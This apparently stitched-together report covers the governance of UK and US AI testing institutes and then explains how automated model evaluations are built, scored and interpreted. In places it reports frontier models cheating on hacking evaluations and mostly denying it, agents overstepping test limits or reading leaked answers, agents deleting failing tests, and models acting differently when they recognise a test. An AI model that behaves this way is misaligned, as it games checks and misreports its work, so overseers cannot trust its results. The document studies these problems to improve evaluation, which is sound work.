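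The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. That is a reasonable aim, because a model that finds software flaws well helps defenders most if they can repair the flaws before an attacker gets a similar model, and each additional organisation with access could leak it. But Britain uses much of the same software and would have to wait while Americans repaired their systems. The delay also probably made the American review worse, because AISI is good at finding problems. The system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer.

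The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini is Google's model, and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies Washington had approached. Narayan named no other model, so he didn't confirm that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He said that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

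In July, talking mainly about chips, he had told Byrne's committee that the longer-term answer to this kind of dependence was for Britain to secure enough of what it needs now, spread its purchases among suppliers, and make some important things itself. Domestic production won't help AISI much, because he also said that the government was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model.

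### What a compulsory test would change

The American AI Security Act would create a compulsory system, under which companies could no longer refuse to give the government access to covered models. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, before releasing a covered model, or after modifying one substantially, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would then have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to find out whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

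The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also makes the quality of the tests depend on the NSA's staffing. Suppose that five developers each submit four models a year. If those 20 reviews took 30 days each, the NSA would have one or two under way at any time, or three or four if every review needed the extension. A well-staffed team could manage that, but a team that fell behind would have to rush its tests or let models through unexamined.

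The bill has little chance of passing in its present form. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one ends in early January 2027, so the bill's sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce it again.

The EU already has compulsory powers of a different kind. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a wider risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. However,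 developers don't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so the first government test may come after release.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Can the company decline? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK agreements | AISI | Yes | No |
| US agreements and framework | CAISSI and other agencies | Yes, on paper | Not through the agreements, but it has used export controls |
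| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA | No | Yes, until the developer carries out the recommendations or the government misses its deadline |
| EU AI Act | AI Office or experts it appoints | No | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but there is no routine approval before release |

An institute can have legal powers without the skill to use them. Adan and colleagues cite the EU AI Office, which has such powers, as an example of a body that, in the institutes' joint exercises, ran tests others had designed. AISI has plenty of skill but no legal powers.

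British ministers have been moving slowly towards legislation. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, told Narayan that Britain does not require prior approval for AI as it does for medicines. He replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while AISI examines models beforehand and helps developers reduce the risks, according to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He called this "an appropriate starting position". By July he was saying that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month, ministers were asked in a letter, now in the UK Parliament's records, whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

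A British law would help if a company refused access for its own reasons, because the government could make testing a condition of selling in Britain. It would have helped much less in September, because Anthropic would have had to choose between the British market and the goodwill of the White House, which had shut down two of the company's models in June. Under a formal export ban, Anthropic would not have had even that choice. Only an agreement between the British and American governments could settle the matter, and their existing memorandum of understanding on joint testing did not prevent the dispute.

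### Political control of the American centre

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens to arrangements for governing AI. The test requires that outsiders can see what a body does, that some forum can make it explain itself, and that the same forum can impose consequences. It is just as useful for the institutes themselves. Since the spring, it has been getting harder for outsiders to see what CAISSI does.

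In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, has also left, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

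In August, Congress started asking about the halt in publishing. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics worry that political staff could alter or bury the centre's findings to please the technology industry, which has close ties to the administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's first AI czar, has left that post but still sits on the president's technology advisory council. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter lets the executive handle it in secret and at its own discretion, and sidelines consumer protection,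 privacy and civil rights.

Supporters of the new arrangement reply that a centre close to the president will have more prominence, and perhaps more money. The centre was not very influential when it was further away, as the June export ban showed. The example of the British institute, AISI, also supports their argument. AISI now sits in the Cabinet Office, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it has had an interim director from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer judges it more influential across government than its American counterpart.

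But AISI publishes reports that readers can compare with what ministers and developers say. In the summer of 2026 it reported on agents that had overstepped the limits of its tests, even though the findings were awkward for two American companies and for AISI itself. CAISI has published nothing since June, so readers wouldn't know if the White House had suppressed a finding. The most dangerous tests justify leaving details out of a report, but they don't explain why the centre has stopped publishing altogether.

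AISI's accountability to Parliament is patchy. Byrne's committee asked to meet the institute in July, heard nothing definite until September, and was then offered a date when its members would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and gave him eight days to reply. A select committee can embarrass an institute, but it cannot dismiss a director or cut a budget.

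### Depending on the companies

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models may be tempted to be lenient with that company. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research showing that evaluators who depend on industry feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody threatens them. They ask whether an evaluator can choose what to test without the provider's approval and look for serious faults without risking its access. AISI chooses its own methods, but in September 2026 it could not choose which models it tested or count on access to the next one.

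Anthropic left AISI out of Mythos 5.1 a few weeks after the critical report on Mythos 5, but the evidence points to the White House request rather than punishment as the reason. Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States. The report on Mythos 5 also criticised an OpenAI model, and OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. Nobody has shown that AISI softened a finding to keep a company happy, though such self-censorship would be hard to detect from outside.

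A developer that trusts an institute will turn off the model's safeguards for testing, let testers see inside it, and fix the problems they find before release. A law can compel a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily compel the company's engineers to be helpful, for example by mentioning that the model behaves oddly with certain tools. An inspector the company saw as an opponent might get only what the law required and learn less.

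The institutes also recruit from the companies. Burns came from Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work on language models at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditing jobs. A government institute could lose many recruits that way, because there are few places outside the companies to learn how to test these models. It would lose fewer under a narrower rule that kept new recruits away from tests of their former employer's models for a year or two.

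### Law, outside auditors and a clearinghouse

Jay Obernolte's bill would give the American centre a firmer legal basis. It also allows for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War instead, because Commerce exists to promote growth, which can conflict with safety. But a new department would not protect the centre from the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) cites recent Supreme Court decisions that constrain the independence and expertise of federal agencies. A legal duty to publish a summary of each test within, say, 60 days would address the halt in publishing more directly. An administration could still breach that duty, but Congress and the press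 would see the missed deadlines.

Outside auditors would reduce reliance on any one government body. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to confidential information, and to examine the company as a whole as well as its models. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The group also proposes an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Several of its members work for organisations that carry out such assessments, which gives them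 both relevant experience and an interest in the proposal.

The biggest weakness of outside auditing is that the auditor usually depends on the company it audits. Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives have both promoted outside evaluators, but the Associated Press points out that their companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan, would have CAISSI license auditors and require frontier developers to have one, but the developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Gottheimer also objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about biological weapons and the most serious cyber risks, because those tests draw on classified knowledge, but many other checks, such as whether a company follows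 its own safety policy, require no clearance.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse to keep developers from choosing their own auditors. Developers that opted in would pay fees to a federal body, which would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. A developer that disliked a critical report could no longer hire a more lenient firm the following year. Auditors would have less reason to please any particular company, and new auditing firms could get work without contacts at the laboratories.

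Developers could opt out of the clearinghouse. If four companies each paid a quarter of the fees, a threat by one to leave would put 25% of the budget at risk, and the clearinghouse would have its own motive to treat that company leniently. Compulsory fees would solve this, but they would need a majority in Congress. The government would also oversee the clearinghouse directly, so an administration that can silence CAISI might be able to influence which auditors get accredited. The clearinghouse would therefore need the same duty to publish as the centre, covering each assignment as well as each result.

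## How an automated evaluation is built and run

In an automated evaluation, software sets a model tasks, records what it does and scores the result with little human labour. Once an institute has a model, it has to turn a broad worry, such as whether the model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, into tasks that software can mark. Much of the work is done before testing begins.

### From a harm to a task

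The tester starts with the decision the result will inform, because one harm can call for several different tests. A minister deciding whether to warn hospitals needs to know what a criminal could do with the model today, while a developer choosing between two versions only needs to know which is more dangerous. A test isn't worth running if every possible score would lead to the same decision. According to the AI Security Institute, the French institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to work out which results would change the next step.

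Then the tester breaks the harm into the abilities needed to cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a nuclear accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. A hospital attack can be split in a similar way, since the attacker has to find a weak point, get in, move from one computer to the next, reach the records that matter and stay unnoticed long enough to do damage.

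Scores for separate steps are hard to convert into an overall risk. If a model has an independent 80% chance of completing each of five steps, it will complete all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But a criminal who can do the hardest step without the model, or retry a failed one, will do much better. Jackson and colleagues discuss using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, to show how a later step depends on an earlier one. Someone still has to supply the probabilities, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. The reactor method also assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model.

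Next, the tester writes down which ability the test should measure. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the institutes' joint guide, recommends a precise definition and a list of what it leaves out. "Hacking ability" is too broad, because a model might write excellent code and still fail to navigate an unfamiliar computer. "Finding a given piece of information on an unfamiliar computer" is narrow enough to test.

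### One task in Inspect

Inspect, a toolkit that UK AISI develops with Meridian Labs, comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Its documentation includes a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden on a practice computer. In a simplified version, the model might search 300 ordinary files for the one that contains the code word heron-4471. This version would be harmless because the model touches no real system and learns nothing dangerous.

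Inspect divides a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table with one row per task. The input column would hold the instruction ("One file on this computer contains a code word beginning with 'heron'. Find it and submit it"), and the target column would hold the answer, heron-4471. The row also lists the files that Inspect should copy onto the practice computer. More rows could hold harder versions of the search, such as one with the word in a compressed folder or split between two files.

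The solver produces the model's answer. For a plain question, it sends the question to the model and collects the reply. The code-word task needs an agent, so the solver runs a loop. The model reads the instruction and chooses a command, Inspect runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses another until it submits an answer. A competent model might list the folders, search every file for "heron", and submit the match within a few messages. The tester decides which tools the model gets, such as a command line and the programming language Python. In the documentation's example, the model has three attempts and 30 messages. A tester can also cap time, cost or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

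The agent works in a sandbox, a software environment sealed off from the rest of the system, so if it deletes every file, it damages only a copy.

The scorer compares the submission with the target. In the documentation's example, it passes any answer that contains the target. That works for a model that submits one word, but an agent that pasted the contents of all 300 files into its answer would also pass. The tester could prevent this by requiring an exact match, so even on a task this simple, an ability score depends partly on one line of marking code.

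Inspect then calculates the share of tasks solved and a measure of uncertainty, and saves a log of every message, command and output. NAAIMES wants evaluators to store with each log the model version, the company serving the model, the settings and the exact version of the test, so that others can repeat the test later. It also recommends small trial runs before the full one. A setup mistake such as a missing search tool will show up in five tasks, which cost much less to run than 500.

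The final report should give the test's purpose, the settings, the number of tasks and attempts, the uncertainty, and whether the safeguards were on. NAAIMES also considers it best practice to write and approve the plan, and even a draft of the report, before the model arrives. This makes it harder to pick the most striking result afterwards and saves time for an institute that has only a few days with a model before release.

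### Question sets, agent tasks and other variants

The simplest tests are question sets, which the model answers without using tools. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, although a model guessing among four options will score about 25% without knowing anything. Free-form answers are harder to mark. One question in Inspect's documentation asks how to store passwords securely, and the target answer recommends "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt". Recommending scrypt with a salt is also good advice, but a program that checks for the target's exact words would mark it wrong. Inspect can therefore use a model to judge whether the answer matches the target. By default, the grader is the model being tested, so a careful tester will choose a different one.

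FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a much larger question set, DualChem, which the data company Scale AI developed with the American centre and released in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. It measures whether a model answers correctly and whether it answers at all.

Long agent tasks are larger versions of the code-word search. An agent may run for hours on a network of practice computers and issue hundreds of commands. Testers often divide such a task into stages so they can distinguish an agent that completes six stages out of ten from one that fails immediately. NAAIMES left agent tests out of its first guide, partly because they raise extra questions about the sandbox and the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, but its members plan to give agents particular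 attention next. Long tasks are expensive to write and run, so a test may contain only a few dozen of them, which makes the scores less precise.

To test a model's safeguards, the tester sends requests that the model should refuse, some of them disguised, and counts how often it helps. The test also needs harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about which household cleaners are unsafe to mix. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

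Other tests measure how a model tends to behave when nobody asks it to do harm. A tester could run the software-repair agent 200 times on a bug it can't fix, and count how often it reports that it failed and how often it deletes the failing test. Testers measuring ability try to bring out the model's best performance, but a test of tendencies should resemble ordinary use, because unusual prompts may produce unusual behaviour.

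Models can also write tests. One could produce hundreds of versions of the code-word task overnight, with different file names and hiding places, and a short program could confirm that each has a solution. This is relatively safe because the answer is easy to check. Letting a model write questions on chemistry or law is riskier, since it may put a wrong answer in the target column, and a similar model under test may make the same mistake and be marked correct. Someone who knows the subject should check at least a sample.

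### What automation saves, and what people still do

Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 models, which makes about 18,000 answers at one per question. If a chemist took three minutes to mark each answer, marking them all would take 900 hours, or about 22 working weeks, and cost $54,000 at $60 an hour. A model that used 2,000 tokens per answer, at $5 per million tokens, could mark them all for $180. The chemist might still check 500 of the model's marks, which would take 25 hours and cost $1,500. These times and prices are assumptions, but automatic marking would still be far cheaper even if they were wrong by a factor of five.

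Automation saves much less time on writing the questions. Experts curated DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. At four hours per question, this work would take 2,400 hours, more than twice as long as marking all the answers by hand. The saving grows with each new model because the institute can reuse the questions.

Evaluators also have to measure how well people do on the same tasks. A model's score of 40% means little to a minister who doesn't know whether a professional would score 20% or 95%. UK AISI built a "human agent" option into Inspect for this purpose, so that a person can attempt the same computing task as a model. These human baselines are expensive. If 50 tasks take a specialist eight hours each and three specialists attempt every task, the institute pays for 1,200 hours, which at £100 an hour is £120,000. A baseline with one person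 per task would be cheaper, but its scores would partly reflect which specialist attempted each task.

People also read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. A score of zero on the code-word task could mean that the model didn't know how to search, that it refused, or that the sandbox had crashed. NIST reports that models can help review transcripts, and that they did so best when testers gave them concrete examples of behaviour to look for and behaviour to ignore. It expects evaluators to keep combining automated review with manual inspection. UK AISI has an open-source tool for analysing transcripts, Inspect Scout, and in February 2026 published a guide to using it.

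### How much a score can tell

Suppose a model solves 62 of 100 tasks. If the tasks are a fair sample of all tasks of that kind, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 52% to 72%. A score of 55% lies well inside that range, so the tester can't distinguish it from 62% on these totals alone. The institute needs four times as many tasks to halve the width of the interval.

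NAAIMES recommends using a power analysis to work out the number of tasks in advance. If two models' true success rates are 62% and 55%, and each takes a separate set of tasks, a tester needs about 770 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few institutes could afford to run that many long agent tasks.

A cheaper way to compare two models is to give both the same tasks and compare the results task by task. If the stronger model solves all 55 tasks that the weaker one solves, plus seven more, all seven disagreements go the same way. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided only about 1.6% of the time. But the totals could also be 62 and 55 if one model alone solved 17 tasks and the other alone solved 10. In that case, equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 25% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an institute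 publishes only the two totals.

Repeated attempts can also make a test look larger than it is. A model that tries 20 tasks five times each produces 100 results, but if it nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given task, the tester learns little more than from 20 results. The interval around 62% would then run from about 41% to 83%. Repeats are still useful because a model's answers vary between runs. NAAIMES notes that this happens even with the deliberate randomness set to zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests.

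In its report AI 800-3, NIST proposes dealing with both problems by using a statistical method called a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of success. An AI model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one whose ability is one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. Fitting the statistical model to the whole table of results at once shows how much of a score comes from the AI model, how much from easy tasks and how much from luck. NIST tried the method on 22 leading AI models and three well-known question sets and found that in many cases it gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. But the statistical model has to describe the data correctly, as ExecutiveGov points out. A tester with 30 tasks may have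 too little data to check that.

AI 800-3 also distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. A minister who asks what a model can do wants the second figure. Suppose a model always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the others wrong. It will score exactly 50% on every run of that test, but its accuracy on all similar questions could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%, because the 100 in the test may be easier or harder than the rest.

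Small samples are least informative about rare behaviour, which is often what matters for downside risk. If an agent behaves well in all of 300 runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in less than about 1% of runs. An agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of passing all 300. If customers then run it a million times a day, it will misbehave about 1,000 times daily.

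### Elicitation and the number of attempts

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, to bring out a model's full ability. The number of attempts can greatly change the measured success rate. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Testers call this probability "pass at ten".

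| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

The attempts may not be independent. An average of 10% can also mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, in which case extra attempts won't help. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart from the log, but not from the average.

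The right number of attempts depends on the harm. An attacker who can keep trying, and can see when an attempt has worked, needs only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success and, at $2 each, cost $600. A tester who stopped after ten attempts would probably have seen only failures. For a hospital that wants an agent to handle appointments, the concern is instead occasional failure. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets through ten appointments without a mistake only 35% of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for measuring this kind of reliability as well as average accuracy.

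Computing power matters as much as the number of attempts. Most tests cap how much of it an agent can use. In mid-2026 UK AISI showed that raising the cap changed how capable agents appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A chart of progress may therefore partly reflect how much computing power the testers allowed. But comparisons need a cap, since otherwise a model could beat a rival just by using more computing power. The American guidance sets a fixed limit, such as 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent, according to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026). A fixed limit is fine for ranking models, but an estimate of risk should also include a run with as much computing power as a serious attacker could obtain.

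The prompt also affects how well a model performs. UK AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft, with inconsistent methods that often don't carry over from one model to another, and has standardised how its own teams do it. Because two models may each do best with a different prompt, NAAIMES recommends always marking answers the same way but allowing prompts to differ when the goal is to find out what each model can do.

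Too much tuning causes the opposite error. If a tester tries 40 prompts on the same tasks and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the tasks into three separate groups. The tester uses two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only once, for the reported score.

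Setting aside tasks for tuning helps prevent overfitting but makes the final score much less precise. With 100 tasks, only 22 may be left for the final score, and the 95% interval around a score of 62% will then run from about 42% to 82%. NAAIMES calls the percentages for this split a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks used for tuning is usually what matters. A tester with 1,000 tasks might tune on 100 and keep nearly 900 for the score.

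A model can perform below its best even when the tester makes no mistakes, because the provider may be running a compressed copy or one with a shorter context window. NAAIMES suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may be due to a faulty copy.

### How tests fail, and how to repair them

Official American guidance on these problems is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, and comments closed on 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST had not listed a final version among its news by 24 November, so the January text appears to be current. NAAIMES based its own guide on the draft and added more about elicitation, but left out how to interpret results, so a new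 evaluator needs both documents.

#### Leaked tasks

A model may have been trained on the test's questions and answers, in which case a high score partly measures memory. One precaution in the NIST draft is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters included in every copy of the test. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on a copy. The method can't detect training on a forum post that discusses the answers without including the string.

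Keeping test questions secret gives better protection. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on datasets their developers can't see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. It began with models that handle images as well as text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. But outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good.

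Answers can also leak during the test. According to NIST, the American centre found that agents had discovered the solution to one task of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in a configuration file left within reach. Other agents have found solutions online or in a project's stored history. NIST advises testers to close such loopholes, set clear rules in the prompt and search the transcripts for cheating. Switching off internet access also helps when the task doesn't need it. For the code-word task, the tester should check that heron-4471 appears in only one of the files and that the agent can't open the dataset's target column.

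#### Tests that models have outgrown

If two models score 97 and 99 out of 100, the test no longer separates them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a formula for how much a question helps to tell models apart. The formula multiplies two terms. The first is largest when the question's difficulty equals the ability of the best models. The second is (1 − *z*), where *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked, so a half-leaked question helps half as much as a secret one of the same difficulty. Under the simple ability-and-difficulty model above, a question that a model gets right 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as one it gets right half the time.

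Few people can write the harder questions needed when models outgrow a test. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of writing them to rise at an increasing rate as models improve. They also argue that private producers will invest too little because they capture only part of the benefit of a good test. They recommend continuing public investment and secret pools of fresh questions with published procedures. Their formal argument depends on assumed cost curves, but it is easy to document that models outgrow tests. For example, they cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models passed the human level within 18 months. Agent tasks stay useful longer if testers can make them harder by adding computers or defences, which takes less expert time than inventing new questions.

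#### Unreliable graders

Suppose a model truly succeeds on 20% of tasks, and the grader is right 90% of the time about both successes and failures. The grader will correctly pass 18% of answers (0.2 × 0.9) and wrongly pass another 8% (0.8 × 0.1), so the reported score will be 26%. Running more tasks won't remove this error, because the grader will make the same kinds of mistake on those too.

NAAIMES recommends checking the grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and considering a simple rule-based scorer where the answer allows one. Evaluators can also use the human judgements to correct the score. If a grader passes 70% of 1,000 answers, and experts who check 100 of them find its pass rate on that sample five percentage points too high, the corrected estimate is 65%. Statisticians call a more careful version of this prediction-powered inference. The corrected estimate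 is still uncertain because the correction relies on only 100 human judgements. Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes, but two models with similar training may make the same ones.

#### Tasks that don't match the harm

A practice computer has no security team watching it, and a chemistry question doesn't show whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory. Automation makes this problem worse, because testers are tempted to measure whatever software can mark. A program that checks whether an agent found the string heron-4471 is much easier to write than one that judges whether a plan for attacking a hospital would still work once the hospital's staff responded.

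Tests that are closer to real use need more people. In advice that the network released alongside its guide, Singapore's institute discusses testing the whole system people will use in a realistic setting, with a mix of rules, models and people marking the results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, offers a four-stage method for designing such tests around an organisation's own goals.

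Uplift studies measure the harm more directly by comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, an internet search. If 20% of the people without the model complete a task, a study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Recruiting and supervising 160 people can take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. A quick automated test can first show which models to include in an uplift study. CAISSI still issues guidance on methods despite the halt in publishing its assessments. In November it released a draft on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

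#### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report any sign of this next to the score and discuss how much it weakens the result.

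## What government tests have found and what changed as a result

Models can also cheat on tests. In July 2026 AISI searched its hacking evaluations for cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI examined had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. There may have been more cheating than AISI found, because its monitoring program could have missed some cases. A published score may therefore be too high because the model cheated, or too low because the testers did not draw out its full ability.

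### How far open models trail closed ones

Several of the 2026 results concern open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can't withdraw such a model or repair its safeguards after releasing it.

The newest comparison is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two institutes published on 23 July, four days before the deadline that Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, had set for releasing the weights. In one part of the test, models had to turn each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser into a working attack. With credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the best open model until then, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, though with only 41 flaws tested, its true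 success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The strongest closed models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other part was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected networks.

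A few days earlier, AISI had published its first public estimate of the gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and ten at the simulated network. For each open model, the testers then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases. They put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range understates the gap for one of the two open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier itself.

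In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, according to NIST. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were also much easier to hijack and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model from Moonshot, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's.

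For the two open models that both institutes tested in 2026, the estimates are fairly close. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 is based on its judgement that the model matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The figure for DeepSeek comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Open model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
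| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | About 6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, overall ability | About 8 |

CAISI also has the job of promoting American technology, so it has an interest in finding Chinese models inferior. Its results are more believable because AISI, which has no such job, agrees that these models trail by months.

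AISI argues that the gap gives defenders time to prepare before criminals can get similar abilities without safeguards. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was far better at hacking than earlier models. A gap of 4 to 7 months would have given defenders until between August and November. AISI warned that open models might not repeat such a large jump on the same schedule, and in July Kimi K3 was still well behind Mythos Preview.

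A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, though this helps only if the weaker DeepSeek model sometimes succeeds.

The American halt in publishing that began in June was only partial, since the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. But in August Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had stopped publishing its results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers (Khanna, 2026).

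### Persuasion

AISI has also tested how well models change people's minds. Its researchers worked with Oxford University on *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026). The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence because they show what people did as well as what they said they believed.

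The same research programme produced a larger study, which *Science* published on 4 December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues, from a set of 707, with one of 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is the more worrying finding for an election. But the participants had agreed to hold a conversation, and voters can leave one at any time, so the effect in an election may be smaller.

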